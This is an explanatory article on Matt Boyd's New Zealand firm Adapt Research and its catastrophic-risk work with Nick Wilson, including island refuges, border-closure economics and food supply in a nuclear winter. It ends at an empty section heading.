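# Adapt Research: Matt Boyd's research company and its part in New Zealand risk research

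## Who is Matt Boyd, and how did Adapt Research begin?

Adapt Research Ltd is a small, independent New Zealand research company run by Matt Boyd, who trained as a philosopher and then worked for years in health research. Most of its recent work examines how global disasters would affect New Zealand and whether the country could sustain a working civilisation through them. In a press release on one of these studies, the University of Otago called Boyd the company's research director. BusinessDesk, a New Zealand business news service, described him as one of the country's few researchers on threats to humanity's future.

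### Two kinds of risk, and an unusual country

Two terms recur in Boyd's work, and people often confuse them. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people across the whole world. One example is nuclear war, which could kill people directly and also throw up enough soot to cool the climate and cut harvests in countries that no missile hit. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. An example is the worst case Boyd described in the University of Otago's release, in which several genetically engineered pandemic organisms get out at the same time.

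A war that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Specialists sometimes confuse these terms too. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and Boyd has admitted to confusing that figure with the chance of extinction. He did so in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. He added that a "mere" global catastrophe could also derail the work of preventing an existential one.

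New Zealand is remote and grows far more food than its people eat. In *The Scholar of Doom*, an interview in the October 2021 issue of North & South, Boyd added hydroelectricity and a high level of trust in government to these advantages. They make the country a candidate for what Boyd and his co-authors call an island refuge, an island nation that could keep a complex technological society going while a catastrophe destroys others.

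But New Zealand's farms depend on imports. In later forum comments, Boyd pointed out that the country imports all of its refined fuel, and that without diesel, fertiliser and farm chemicals its harvests would be much smaller and hard to distribute. Hydroelectricity can do little to replace the diesel that tractors use. By 2025 Adapt Research was describing the country's isolation, which might keep out a virus, as a possible strategic liability, because nearly every global catastrophe would bring down international trade.

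### From memes to operating theatres

Boyd received a PhD in 2011 from Victoria University of Wellington, in the school that houses philosophy, history and political science. His profile on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, gives the date but no thesis title. Boyd later described the subject as technology and human nature.

Boyd's early publications were in the philosophy of biology and dealt with how culture changes over time. In "The Case for Memes", from 2008, he defended the idea that units of culture (a tune, a technique, a turn of phrase) spread and evolve by copying, somewhat as genes do. Critics had objected that people reconstruct ideas instead of copying them, that the copies are too inaccurate, and that nobody can trace clean lines of descent. Boyd argued only that the critics had failed to show that replication, faithful copying and lineages were absent from culture, which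 is a weaker claim than that they are present. Yet when he reviewed a book that explained economic change by treating habits and routines as replicators, he complained that relying on replicators made the account less general.

The motto on the company's blog, "As we build our world we build our minds", also grew out of Boyd's doctoral work. In a post from around 2018 that relaunched the theme, Adapt Research traced it to a blog he had kept while writing his PhD. The idea is that people make tools, cities and institutions, then grow up among them and are shaped by them in how they think. On this view, some surroundings hold back mental development and others promote it. If that is right, choosing which technologies to build partly means choosing what kind of minds the next generation will have. The motto predates the company's focus on catastrophe and has little obvious connection to it,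 though both start from the observation that people create the conditions they live under.

After his doctorate, Boyd joined the Centre for Medical and Health Sciences Education at the University of Auckland, where a large team was studying why surgical staff fail to share information. For *Multidisciplinary operating room simulation-based team training to reduce treatment errors*, Weller, Cumin and colleagues (2015) put 20 complete surgical teams, 120 people in all, through a day of staged emergencies with realistic models that bled. Before each case, they gave each team member one fact about the patient that the others didn't have, such as that the patient carried an asthma inhaler. Afterwards they discussed with the team whether each fact had been shared, and why. Scores on an index of risky team behaviour fell from 0.15 in the first case of the day to 0.056 in the last.

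Improvement within a single training day proves little about ordinary work, so the team then observed real surgery. Weller, Cumin and colleagues reported the results in *Improved scores for observed teamwork in the clinical environment* (2016). Observers whom Boyd had helped to train scored 224 operations before the courses and 213 after them, and the index fell from 0.41 to 0.32. The team extrapolated from another group's research to suggest that a change of this size might mean 14% fewer complications and deaths. The design supports this estimate only weakly, because there was no control group, different pairs of observers scored the operations before and after the courses, and the observers knew which were which. Information sharing between professions improved, but sharing within each profession got worse at the start and end of operations.

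The earliest firm date for Adapt Research is 5 August 2016, when the author note to the 2016 paper listed Boyd at both Adapt Research Ltd, Wellington, and the National Health Committee, a body within the Ministry of Health that advised on which treatments deserved public money. No reliable date for the company's registration is available. The July 2015 paper lists Boyd only at the University of Auckland, which is weak evidence that the company did not yet exist. Researchers often give the affiliation they held when they did the work, and the simulations for that paper ran from October 2012 to July 2013.

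The two affiliations suggest that Boyd either started the company alongside a public-sector job or was moving from one to the other. A year later, *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* (2017), a study by Boyd, Baker and colleagues of whether New Zealand should ever close its borders completely, listed Adapt Research as Boyd's only affiliation. He was still in Wellington then. He later moved to Reefton, a former goldmining town in the South Island, and told North & South that he did so because of Wellington house prices, not for safety.

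### How catastrophe crowded out the rest

The blog is the best record of how the company's subject changed. Of its six earliest posts, from about 2017, two were on pandemics, two on artificial intelligence (AI) and two on health care. The health care posts were on questions relevant to a health ministry, such as whether an expensive heart procedure is worth its cost for patients with mild symptoms, and whether hospital staff should repeat instructions back to each other. In one of the pandemic posts, Adapt Research remarked that the Ministry of Health's 2017 pandemic plan mostly cited other government documents and seldom the academic literature.

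The mixture of topics lasted into 2018. Posts from around then cover how PHARMAC, the agency that buys New Zealand's publicly funded medicines, should assess people's needs; falls among older people; whether lifespans differed by occupation a century ago; and whether a phone's voice assistant gives decent advice on quitting smoking. Another announces an article on existential risks from a New Zealand perspective.

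After Covid-19 emerged, Adapt Research published nine consecutive posts in 2020 and 2021 that were all about pandemics and large-scale risk, including border closure, the World Health Organization's slowness to raise the alarm, and the United Nations' neglect of extinction risks. In its post on New Zealand's border closure in March 2020, the company described the closure as one measure against one catastrophe and urged readers to get used to preparing for others. It wrote about nuclear war in 2022 and later about the failure of whole electricity grids.

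Adapt Research never entirely stopped working on health, but it later approached the subject on a larger scale. In 2017 it would have studied what a treatment costs per patient. Its posts from 2025 include one on whether New Zealand could supply the medicines that doctors commonly prescribe in acute care if world trade collapsed, and another on how many former leaders of nuclear-armed states had been ill in office.

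Boyd, a health researcher, began working on catastrophic risk before Covid-19. The border closure paper came out in 2017, and he told North & South that when he presented the idea at a conference in Rotorua, the audience was twenty people at most. Commenting on a paper that Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp released at the end of 2021, Boyd wrote that he had worked on existential risk for five or six years. That would put the start at around 2016, about when the company first appears in print. Catastrophic risk was one of the company's subjects nearly from the beginning, and it replaced the others over the next few years.

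Boyd gave his own explanation in the same comment. He had worked on healthcare safety, which deals with risks to one person at a time, and then on public health, which deals with risks to a population. Extinction risk seemed to him "the important and interesting limit of this". He explains how the subjects fit together more than why he changed his mind when he did, and he points to no single event.

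The same arithmetic applies to medical treatments and extinction risks. Health economists compare treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is one year of life in full health. Boyd claims that extinction risks rank as a high priority under this calculation, even when it counts only people who are alive now. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose five million New Zealanders have an average of 40 healthy years left each, or 200 million QALYs in total. If some danger has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone, the expected loss is 20,000 QALYs a year. A programme that cut the danger by a tenth would save 2,000 QALYs a year, and a government willing to pay NZ$50,000 per QALY should pay up to NZ$100 million a year for it.

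The programme's value depends heavily on the probability used. If the annual chance were 1 in 10 million instead, the same programme would be worth NZ$100,000 a year, which might pay for one analyst. There is no trial data for human extinction as there is for a heart procedure, and honest estimates can differ by a factor of a thousand. Boyd's argument establishes that taking these risks seriously doesn't require an exotic moral theory, but it can't by itself establish how seriously to take them.

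### A utilitarian with reservations

In the North & South interview, Boyd described his approach as utilitarian, meaning that it seeks the greatest benefit for the greatest number of people, including future generations. He was responding to the problem that if New Zealand shuts itself off to preserve civilisation, it may have to turn away people who will die outside. Boyd acknowledged that deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results, would object that letting someone die is always wrong. He considers it acceptable for the refuge to turn people away, since anyone who comes in might carry the infection or strain the food supply. For the same reason, he dislikes the idea's popular name, the "lifeboat", because it encourages people to head there.

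Boyd thinks an island refuge should preserve a society, not just a few survivors. Earlier researchers had looked for places where anyone at all might survive and had come up with very small islands, possibly the Pitcairns. Boyd argues that a few dozen people there could not do brain surgery or build rockets, because such skills depend on a huge base of knowledge and the industries that support it, and that losing them could set humanity back thousands of years. So he and his colleagues considered only islands with more than 200,000 people. He takes the same view of his own survival. He keeps more than six weeks of food, and a solar charger for his phone because all three roads out of Reefton run through a river valley, but he has no bunker and thinks living in one would be a nightmare.

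Uncomfortably, the places this reasoning favours, New Zealand, Australia and Iceland, are rich and largely European. Boyd calls this the "white-saviour criticism" and says he understands it. He replies that these islands happen to be the best equipped at present, and that others such as Fiji or Jamaica could become refuges with the right preparation. He has also proposed that refuge islands use work visas to host hundreds of people from every nation, in rotation, so that their languages and cultures would survive too. When the interviewer said that this sounded like a zoo, Boyd answered that the people would benefit, while zoo animals do not. That is a fair reply, but it leaves open who would choose the few hundred.

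Boyd has been more doubtful about utilitarianism in writing than he was on the telephone, so the label "utilitarian" needs some care. In his forum comments he questions total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the most total wellbeing. He often prefers a maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and he gives weight to fairness and to keeping treaties even when these do not maximise anything. He also rejects strong longtermism, the view that effects on the very distant future should dominate our choices today. Its defenders multiply a small change in extinction risk by the number of people who might one day live, possibly quadrillions. Boyd objects that nobody thinks humans have a duty to breed up to the Earth's carrying capacity now, so we can infer little about how many people there should be from how many there could be. He does not accept that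 people are harmed by never existing.

This is in some tension with the interview. If extinction doesn't harm the people who would have lived afterwards, future generations can't be the main reason to prevent it. But if people are going to exist, it still matters what sort of world they inherit, and a refuge that preserved medicine and engineering would serve them well. Boyd relies on two other reasons for preventing extinction. The first is that it would kill everyone now living. The second comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who emphasises the projects that pass from one generation to the next. Boyd sees value in some humans surviving to continue this work, but he doesn't think there need to be as many of them as possible.

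Boyd's reserve is also practical. In his experience, ministers and officials find talk of the far future esoteric, but they already talk about cost-effectiveness. He has suggested that even convinced longtermists would get further by arguing in those terms, and that a paper with a hundred citations matters less than one good summary that persuades the minister making the decision.

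## How is the company organised and paid for, and how does it compare with other catastrophic risk groups?

Clients commission some of Adapt Research's work, setting the question and paying for the research. For the rest, Boyd and his co-authors choose the question, then either find a donor or go ahead without one. The split between these sources isn't public, because New Zealand doesn't require a private company this small to publish its accounts.

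### Clients, donors and unpaid time

There is little evidence of commissioned work. ZoomInfo's *Adapt Research*, an entry in a commercial business directory, describes the company as a supplier of bespoke research. It names two clients: the United Nations Foundation, an American charity that supports the UN's work, and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group on existential risk at the University of Oxford that closed in 2024. Both are plausible clients for someone who writes about extinction risk and international policy. But the entry gives no dates, fees or report titles, and business directories are often wrong about small firms, so it suggests but does not prove that the company worked for them.

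ZoomInfo lists no health clients for the company. The company's early posts on health care don't prove that it was paid for such work, though some may well have come out of paid research, and Boyd's time at the National Health Committee would have introduced him to agencies that pay for it. The operating theatre studies belonged to a University of Auckland team.

Funding from donors is better documented. In *Risk and Resilience in the Face of Global Catastrophe*, Boyd (2023) thanked the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism fund that supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future, for a grant towards a study of New Zealand's food supply in a nuclear winter. The money went to the study's lead author, Nick Wilson, a professor of public health at the University of Otago Wellington. Boyd did not state the amount. A grant for the pair's research therefore need not pass through Adapt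 Research.

The largest project with known outside funding is the Aotearoa New Zealand Catastrophe Resilience Project, or NZCat, which examined how the country would cope with a northern hemisphere nuclear war and reported in 2023. In *Submission to the New Zealand Government*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues called it "philanthropically funded, non-profit, non-partisan" and independent, but did not name a donor or give a sum. Boyd's thanks to the Long-Term Future Fund cover only the food study, so they do not show that it also paid for NZCat. The donor's identity matters because the team urged the government to invest in biofuel plants, coastal shipping and seed stockpiles. There is no sign that a donor shaped this advice, but readers cannot rule out a commercial interest without knowing who paid.

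Some of the self-directed work takes time but little money, and two people can do it with a laptop. In *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, Boyd and Wilson (2025) estimated how much food the city of Palmerston North could grow for itself if imports stopped. They measured lawns on Google Earth and checked them against Google Street View and the photographs on a property website. Both of them measured the same 20 properties to see whether they agreed, and then one of them measured the rest. They had already tried the method in another town, where they could visit the sites and compare them with the images. They chose the crops with a technique from their earlier work, which runs in Excel.

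New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, covered the study in *Researchers ask how we could survive a nuclear war, in Palmerston North* (2025) and described the Adapt Research team as supporting a charity called Islands for the Future of Humanity. The charity had spent less than NZ$1,000 in total by the end of March 2025, so it can't have paid for much of the work. Unless there was another donor, the authors probably covered the cost with their own time.

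### Boyd, Wilson and a changing team

Boyd is the only person involved throughout the company's work. The NZCat team listed Ben Payne, a disaster and risk specialist, as affiliated with both Adapt Research and Massey University. ZoomInfo estimates that the company has one to ten employees, which is consistent with this but adds no detail.

The other members of the NZCat team came from outside the company. Adapt Research credited the project to Boyd, Payne, Wilson, Simon Terry and Sam Ragnarsson, a data specialist who co-founded an organisation called Rongo. Mike Hodgkinson co-wrote a later post on coastal shipping, and only Boyd and Wilson wrote the Palmerston North study that followed. Judging by these lists of authors, which don't show who drew a salary, Boyd seems to keep few permanent staff, if any, and to assemble a larger team when a project has money for one.

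Boyd and Wilson's partnership depends on a public institution, the University of Otago, for some of its reach. Wilson is a professor there, while Boyd has only the company and the charity. *New Zealand island nations could produce enough food in nuclear winter* (2023), a report on the science news site Phys.org, accurately describes Boyd as an "independent researcher". The university has issued press releases about the pair's studies, and its public health blog republished a post in which they warned that nuclear war could reduce New Zealand society to mere survival.

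### What the charity is for

Islands for the Future of Humanity joined New Zealand's charities register on 14 October 2024. According to the Charities Register's *Islands for the Future of Humanity*, the trust aims to educate people, businesses and government about global catastrophic risks and how to reduce them, through free webinars, talks and a public collection of evidence. It has three trustees. Boyd is executive director and chairs the trust, Pia Johanson is manager and secretary, and Ragnarsson looks after policy and data.

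The charity's first annual return, for the year to 31 March 2025, records income of NZ$2,000 and spending of NZ$924. A small income was to be expected because the charity had been registered for less than six months of that year, but it is too little to employ anybody. The next return was due on 30 September 2026, and the trustees had not filed it as of June 2026.

Tax is one reason for the owner of a research company to set up a charity as well. New Zealanders who give to an approved charity can claim back a third of the gift. Donors to Adapt Research would get nothing back. The charity, Islands for the Future of Humanity, advertises the tax credit on the fundraising site Givealittle, where it asks for money for blogs, public meetings, online events and work with journalists.

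A charity also can't share its surplus among owners, and it has to file public returns, so anyone can look up its exact income, while the company's remains private. Some foundations give only to registered charities, so the new body may be eligible for grants that the company wasn't, though its first return shows no large grant. A New Zealand charity can campaign for its cause but can't exist to promote a party or candidate, a restriction that doesn't apply to companies.

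The company is meant to do research and the charity to explain it to the public, but in practice their work overlaps a good deal. RNZ called the charity independent, which is true in law, but Boyd runs both and has signed articles on behalf of the two together. The charity's interests may be widening. In March 2026 Wilson and Ragnarsson wrote in *Resiliency Examples to Global Catastrophic Risk among Island Jurisdictions* that "our organisation" had so far concentrated on New Zealand, and they looked for useful examples in places such as Iceland, Singapore and Taiwan. They also invited readers to join open calls.

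### Larger groups, and one nearby

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is part of the University of Cambridge and studies threats that could end or permanently damage civilisation. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) is based in Lafayette, Colorado, and works on how to feed the world when a catastrophe ruins harvests or supply chains. Unlike the Cambridge centre, Adapt Research is not part of a university, and its remit is not worldwide.

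Author lists give a rough idea of the difference in size. *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field's publications, had nine authors, two of them at ALLFED and three at the Cambridge centre. These are minimum staff numbers, since a group is unlikely to put all its staff on one paper. Even so, each group had at least as many people on this one article as Boyd and Wilson had for the whole Palmerston North study.

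Bigger networks also make different research possible. Jehn (2025), with co-authors in Frankfurt, Potsdam, Princeton and Christchurch, studied the food trade of the entire world and found that it can absorb minor disruptions but not major ones. Boyd and Wilson work at a local scale. To estimate how Palmerston North's crops would do in a nuclear winter, they multiplied normal yields by 0.391, a figure from another team's global study for a war that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the air. If that figure is wrong, so is their estimate, and they can't check it themselves. But local studies are still needed, because a council can't learn from a global study how much farmland it needs at the edge of town.

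The nearest local comparison is the McGuinness Institute, a Wellington think tank that studies government strategies and long-term planning, with nuclear war as one topic among many. In 2022 it published an updated version of *New Zealand After Nuclear War*, a publicly funded report that Wren Green and two co-authors wrote in 1987 for the New Zealand Planning Council, an official advisory body. Adapt Research, a very small company, has also taken up the subject, and Boyd and Wilson still cite Green's work from that period.

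Boyd has kept in touch with the larger groups for years. Adapt Research reported on Cambridge's catastrophic risk conference in April 2022, and on 21 October that year Boyd gave a seminar at the Cambridge centre ahead of NZCat. About the last half hour of the 90-minute recording is questions, so specialists could object before most of the work was done. He returned for the Cambridge conference on 17 and 18 September 2024. In 2025 he attended and wrote about a United Nations meeting on disaster risk and a symposium on systemic risk in Paris.

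In May 2026 Boyd gave two talks in Alicante, Spain, at the European conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional body for people who study risk of any kind. He prepared both with Wilson, one on the lessons of Covid-19 and the other on why societies keep making themselves fragile, and he attended on behalf of the company and the charity. These contacts gave him an audience and some criticism, but they are not a formal partnership, and he was not one of the nine ALLFED and Cambridge researchers who wrote the review together.

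Boyd also takes part in the Effective Altruism Forum, where he publishes summaries of his papers and challenges other people's. The movement behind the forum runs the fund that supported the food study.

### What independence buys, and what it costs

The clearest benefit is the freedom to choose subjects. In 2025 Boyd published an analysis of what twelve acclaimed films can teach about surviving a global catastrophe, a study that a government department would be very unlikely to commission. He and Wilson also worked on nuclear winter and island refuges without waiting for officials to take an interest.

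But a researcher who needs grants is still partly bound by other people's priorities. In comments on the forum, Boyd told a philanthropic funder that its pandemic plan covered prevention, detection and response technology but should also cover strategy, above all the option for islands to keep a disease out altogether. He wrote that he had already made the point through the funder's calls for ideas and was recommending it "again". He added that people who live on continents underplay islands when they decide what to fund. He has an obvious interest in saying so, though he may also be right.

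Boyd didn't need a private company to criticise officials, though that freedom is also supposed to be a benefit of independence. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, praised a draft government briefing on hazards for looking ahead but faulted it for leaving out nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other global dangers. Wilson signed that article as a professor at a public university, and New Zealand law protects academic freedom and expects universities to act as a critic and conscience of society.

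The company may matter more for the tone of Boyd's writing. In *What the Latest European Risk Analysis Conference Means for Global Risk* (2026), a post about the Alicante conference, he complained of a "myopic focus on 'balancing the books'" and suggested that NZ$18 billion would do more good spent on preparedness than on one road. He wanted global risk to be a central issue in that year's election. A university press office or government client might well have asked him to soften this.

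Boyd went to Alicante to argue that evolutionary theory explains why societies create global risks, and he concluded in the same post that session after session had supported him, often without the speakers knowing it. He acknowledged that the evolutionary framing was deliberately provocative and that he could attend only some of the sessions. But an editor, or a colleague whose job was to disagree, would probably have asked which talks counted against the idea.

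It isn't documented whether anyone reviews the company's work internally, and with so few people it is hard to see who would. Its journal papers do get outside peer review. Boyd and Wilson first published the results of *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption* on the forum, and later added a note that some numbers had changed after peer review. The blog posts and submissions to government, which officials are most likely to read, aren't peer reviewed.

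The company's income is probably unstable, though this too is an inference. Project grants are temporary, the charity's first income was tiny, and nobody has announced long-term funding for the company. A university centre also depends partly on grants, but its university can cover some of its costs between them.

The dependence on Boyd himself is better documented, since he runs both the company and the charity. Wilson could carry on the academic work from Otago, and he and Ragnarsson have written for the charity without Boyd, though their piece on other islands appeared on the Adapt Research blog as a "guest post".

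## What have Boyd and Nick Wilson found together?

Wilson was studying islands and epidemics well before he published with Boyd. *Small islands and pandemic influenza* (Eichner, Schwehm and colleagues, 2009) modelled whether islands could keep influenza out by cutting travel. Wilson conceived the study with Michael Baker, an Otago colleague who later became one of New Zealand's best-known Covid-19 experts. In the model, few islands could keep influenza out by cutting travel alone, and most would also need screening and quarantine.

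Boyd's first known paper with Wilson is the 2017 border closure study, which they wrote with Baker and two others. Its reference list includes tourism figures accessed in July 2015, so the work probably began about two years before publication. Many of the study's infection rates and hospital costs came from Wilson's earlier research on the 2009 influenza pandemic.

Boyd's training is easier to see in Boyd and Wilson (2018), an article in *Existential Risks* on how much New Zealand should value future people. They calculated that six million people at a time, for the billion years that the Earth may stay habitable, comes to about 75 trillion lives. They didn't treat this number as a reason to spend without limit, since a government would first have to decide whether future lives count and whether to discount them. They wanted it to ask the public through surveys, citizen juries and hui (Māori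 gatherings). In 2025 Boyd and Wilson cited their own survey with John Kerr, in which 56–63% of New Zealanders supported reforms to manage global catastrophic risk. The survey measured support for government action, not how much people value future lives, so their 2018 question is still open.

### When is it worth closing the border?

For the 2017 study, Boyd and colleagues used a spreadsheet to compare the cost of a pandemic with the cost of keeping it out. They modelled a milder pandemic, with half the death rate of the 1918 influenza, that would kill about 12,400 New Zealanders, and a severe one that would kill ten times as many. They valued a year of healthy life at NZ$45,000, roughly the country's income per person. At that rate, saving the life of someone in their late twenties was worth about NZ$1.1 million, and saving someone in their late sixties was worth about half that. Including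 medical bills, the milder pandemic would cost NZ$14.4 billion and the severe one NZ$120.6 billion.

If cargo keeps moving, the main loss from closing the border is tourism. About 151,000 visitors were in the country on an average day, and each spent about NZ$125. That is NZ$19 million a day, or NZ$3.4 billion over 26 weeks. After subtracting this loss, closing the border has a net benefit of NZ$11.0 billion in the milder pandemic.

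Losing trade as well would cost far more. Cargo imports and exports were worth NZ$1.96 billion a week, so 26 weeks without them and a gradual 12-week recovery would cost nearly NZ$63 billion. The severe pandemic would be bad enough to justify that cost, but the milder one wouldn't.

| Closing the border for 26 weeks | Milder pandemic (NZ$ billion) | Severe pandemic (NZ$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Trade continues | +11.0 | +117.2 |
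| Trade falls by half | −21.2 | +85.0 |
| Trade stops | −52.5 | +53.7 |
| Trade continues, but the disease gets in | −3.7 | +6.9 |

The last row is based on the assumptions that a failed closure still prevents a tenth of cases and that tourists take 26 weeks to return. With the same 26-week delay, a closure that works in the milder pandemic is worth NZ$9.3 billion. A government that risks losing NZ$3.7 billion to gain NZ$9.3 billion can expect a net gain if its chance of success is above about 28%, provided that trade continues.

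These results depend on giving lives a dollar value. When the team counted only savings to the health system, a 26-week closure lost NZ$0.6 billion in either pandemic. The estimates of trade losses are also crude. Boyd and his colleagues pointed out that exporters could leave trees growing and cattle on pasture, and could stockpile milk powder. Adding lost imports to lost exports probably overstates the direct loss too, because buyers keep the money they would have spent. But the price of an import can understate its importance, since a tractor is useless without diesel. Boyd and Wilson's later work is largely about this problem.

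New Zealand's actual closure, which began in 2020, lasted 709 days, nearly four times as long as the longest closure in the table. Boyd told North & South that the team had thought about how to get stranded travellers out of the country but had not foreseen managed isolation, the quarantine system that let people in.

### What Covid-19 added

Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared 193 countries over 2020 and 2021 in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*. They used age-adjusted excess deaths, the number above what was expected from earlier years, because reported Covid-19 deaths would have made countries that undercounted them seem more successful than they were.

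Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan had clearly tried to exclude or eliminate the virus. These five averaged 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected, while the others averaged 166.5 more. But four of the five are prosperous islands, and islands in general did much better than other countries (64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 against 194.3). The comparison can't separate the effect of the strategy from the effects of the geography and wealth that made it easier.

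The researchers therefore looked at how long each country kept its borders fully closed. Among the 36 islands in this analysis, all of which had closed fully at some point, longer closures went with fewer deaths. Length of closure and income per person together accounted for 58% of the variation in deaths. In countries that weren't islands, length of closure had no clear correlation with deaths. Only 19 of the islands had data on government corruption, and when the team took corruption into account, the estimated effect of closure in those islands halved and was no longer statistically significant. Less corrupt governments may have responded better overall. Islands that never closed fully also had fewer excess deaths on average than islands that closed for a long time, which again suggests that border closure alone doesn't explain the differences in deaths.

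Boyd and colleagues concluded that strict border measures may not do significant economic harm, because they found no consistent link between such measures and growth. This is less reassuring for a rich country like New Zealand, because in the richest third of countries, those with long closures had growth of −0.9% on the study's measure for 2019–2020, against 1.2% for those with short closures. The difference was not significant among rich islands, but there were only 15 of them.

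Other researchers have found less benefit from closing borders. The 2022 study *Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?* matched places that closed their borders with similar places that had not, and found no significant fall in the rate of new cases afterwards, even on islands. This doesn't directly contradict the work of Boyd's team, because the study measured changes in reported cases soon after a closure, while the team looked at deaths over two years. The study's island estimates were also imprecise. Still, it is a reason not to treat the correlation in islands as proof that closing borders saved lives.

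In a related study, Boyd, Baker and Wilson tested the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their readiness for outbreaks. In *The Global Health Security Index*, they reported that higher scores predicted fewer deaths, but only in countries that are not islands.

The 2026 preprint *Democracy’s crisis advantage seems conditional* found the opposite pattern for democracy. Across 29 islands, more democratic countries had fewer excess deaths after adjustment for income, population and preparedness (p = 0.013, meaning that a link at least this strong would arise by chance about 1.3% of the time if there were no real link). Across 134 other countries, there was almost no link after adjustment (p = 0.47). The island estimate implies that if one island had 125 excess deaths per 100,000, a similar island scoring 0.1 higher on a democracy scale from 0 to 1 would have about 86.

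The difference between islands and other countries held up when the researchers removed each country in turn. However, democracy and low corruption were so closely correlated that the researchers left corruption out of the model, and they couldn't separate the effects of the two. In *Flawed data, and hasty Covid-19 conclusions got preparedness wrong* (2026), Boyd suggested that border controls and elimination need public consent, which democracies may be better at winning. That is plausible, but the preprint's model didn't include control strategies because too few countries had an explicit one. Long closures, honest officials and democracy could each help explain the islands' success, but a few dozen islands are too few to separate their effects.

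### Choosing an island refuge

After the border study, Boyd and Wilson turned from protecting New Zealanders to protecting civilisation. In *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (2020), they compared 20 island states with no land borders and more than 250,000 people each. They used published data in nine areas covering location, population, resources and society to score and rank the islands. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland, with Japan, Malta and the rest well behind.

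A common way to combine separate measures into one score is to give the worst island 0 and the best 1 on each measure, place the others in between, and take an average. Two measures from the pair's 2022 study show how much the result depends on the weights. On food production in a severe nuclear winter, comparing only the three leaders, Australia gets 1, New Zealand 0.09 and Iceland 0. On social capital, which includes health, equality and low crime, Iceland gets 1, New Zealand 0.19 and Australia 0. With equal weights, Australia and Iceland tie at 0.5 and New Zealand gets 0.14. Doubling the weight on food puts Australia ahead of Iceland by 0.67 to 0.33, while doubling the weight on social capital reverses those two scores.

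Using more measures makes the result steadier, but facts about islands can't settle how much weight to give each one, such as social cohesion relative to wheat production. Boyd and Wilson left the weighting for further research. There is a wide gap between Iceland and the next island, so the choice of these three islands is more secure than their order. Boyd told North & South that by October 2021 the ranking used 13 variables and the same three still led.

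The 2020 analysis did not include some things that matter for a refuge, such as how fast a country could close its border and whether its people would want the role. A whole country is also not necessarily the best refuge. Boyd has suggested that the South Island and Tasmania, each separated by sea from the rest of its country, could cooperate in a catastrophe and keep flights running between Christchurch and Hobart.

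Boyd defends turning outsiders away on utilitarian grounds, but they might come anyway. He sees New Zealand's weak military as a drawback and would like countries to agree in advance which islands will serve as refuges. He thinks they would sign because such an agreement is in humanity's long-term interest. This is his least convincing reply, since a government whose own people are dying would have little reason to keep its promise. An agreement would at least give outsiders a say before the border closed.

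Boyd and colleagues cited Pacific islands that kept the 1918 influenza under control with border measures, although those islands only had to deal with arrivals by ship. This evidence counts against an objection Boyd also reports, that closing borders is futile because pandemics have always spread everywhere.

Boyd answers the complaint that the ranking favours rich, largely European countries by saying that they happen to be the best equipped. But the choice of measures affects which countries look well equipped. The 2022 study's measures include internet use, schooling, infrastructure and military spending, which all tend to rise with wealth. They are reasonable measures if the aim is to preserve advanced technology, but less so if it is for people to survive the disaster in decent conditions. Antigua and Barbuda scored 30 out of 100 for health security and still had fewer deaths than expected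 in 2020 and 2021.

### Plenty of food, and not much else

Distance helps a refuge keep people out during a pandemic, but it helps less against abrupt sunlight reduction, when soot or volcanic particles dim the sun, cool the climate and cut harvests. In 2022 Boyd and Wilson took other researchers' estimates of each country's food production and of how far yields would fall after nuclear wars of different sizes. From these they worked out which of 38 island nations could still supply 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, about enough to avoid losing weight. In the worst case, with 150 million tonnes of soot, only five could.

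| Kilocalories produced per person per day | Before the war | 27 million tonnes of soot | 150 million tonnes of soot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 11,463 | 9,483 |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 7,837 | 4,000 |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 6,868 | 3,486 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,153 | 3,146 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,935 | 2,939 |

These figures come from Boyd and Wilson's preprint, and peer review changed some numbers but not the main conclusions. Australia could feed another 85 million people and New Zealand another four million. New Zealand's usual dairy exports alone would cover 142% of its people's energy needs, even after the fall in yields. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands, which are much poorer, would lose hardly any production.

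Researchers dispute how much soot a war would produce. Boyd and Wilson mention one estimate of 30 million tonnes, with a range of 14 to 66 million, for a war between the United States and Russia. The amount matters greatly for Europe and North America but not much for New Zealand, which could still produce enough food for its people even in the worst case. That result depends on farms still having fuel and on someone distributing the food fairly.

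The pair compared islands on 13 measures to see whether a modern society could survive, and not only its people. They averaged each island's ranks, which put Australia first, New Zealand second and Iceland third. The ranks only compare the islands with each other, so a high rank doesn't mean an island is well placed. New Zealand ranks above Iceland on manufacturing, but its score on an index of manufactured exports is less than a hundredth of China's. It also produced only 76% as much energy as it used. One of the 13 measures was the Global Health Security Index. The team later found that this index didn't predict Covid-19 deaths on islands, which suggests that it deserves little weight here.

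Boyd and Wilson then examined New Zealand more closely, updating the themes of Wren Green's 1987 study of nuclear war. They expected conditions to worsen slowly as refined fuel ran low, irreplaceable parts failed and people lost trust in one another. Without refrigeration or transport, food would rot on farms while cities ran short of it. Workers might leave the cities, which would cause more failures, and the country could end up farming much as people did in the 18th century.

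Boyd and Wilson disagreed with Toby Ord, who had written that it was hard to see why New Zealand wouldn't come through a nuclear war with most of its technology intact. They also admitted that earlier work on refuges, including their own, may not have stressed trade enough. Even if New Zealand is one of the best places in the world to be after a nuclear war, as the rankings suggest, it may be unable to keep an industrial society going.

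### NZCat and the diesel problem

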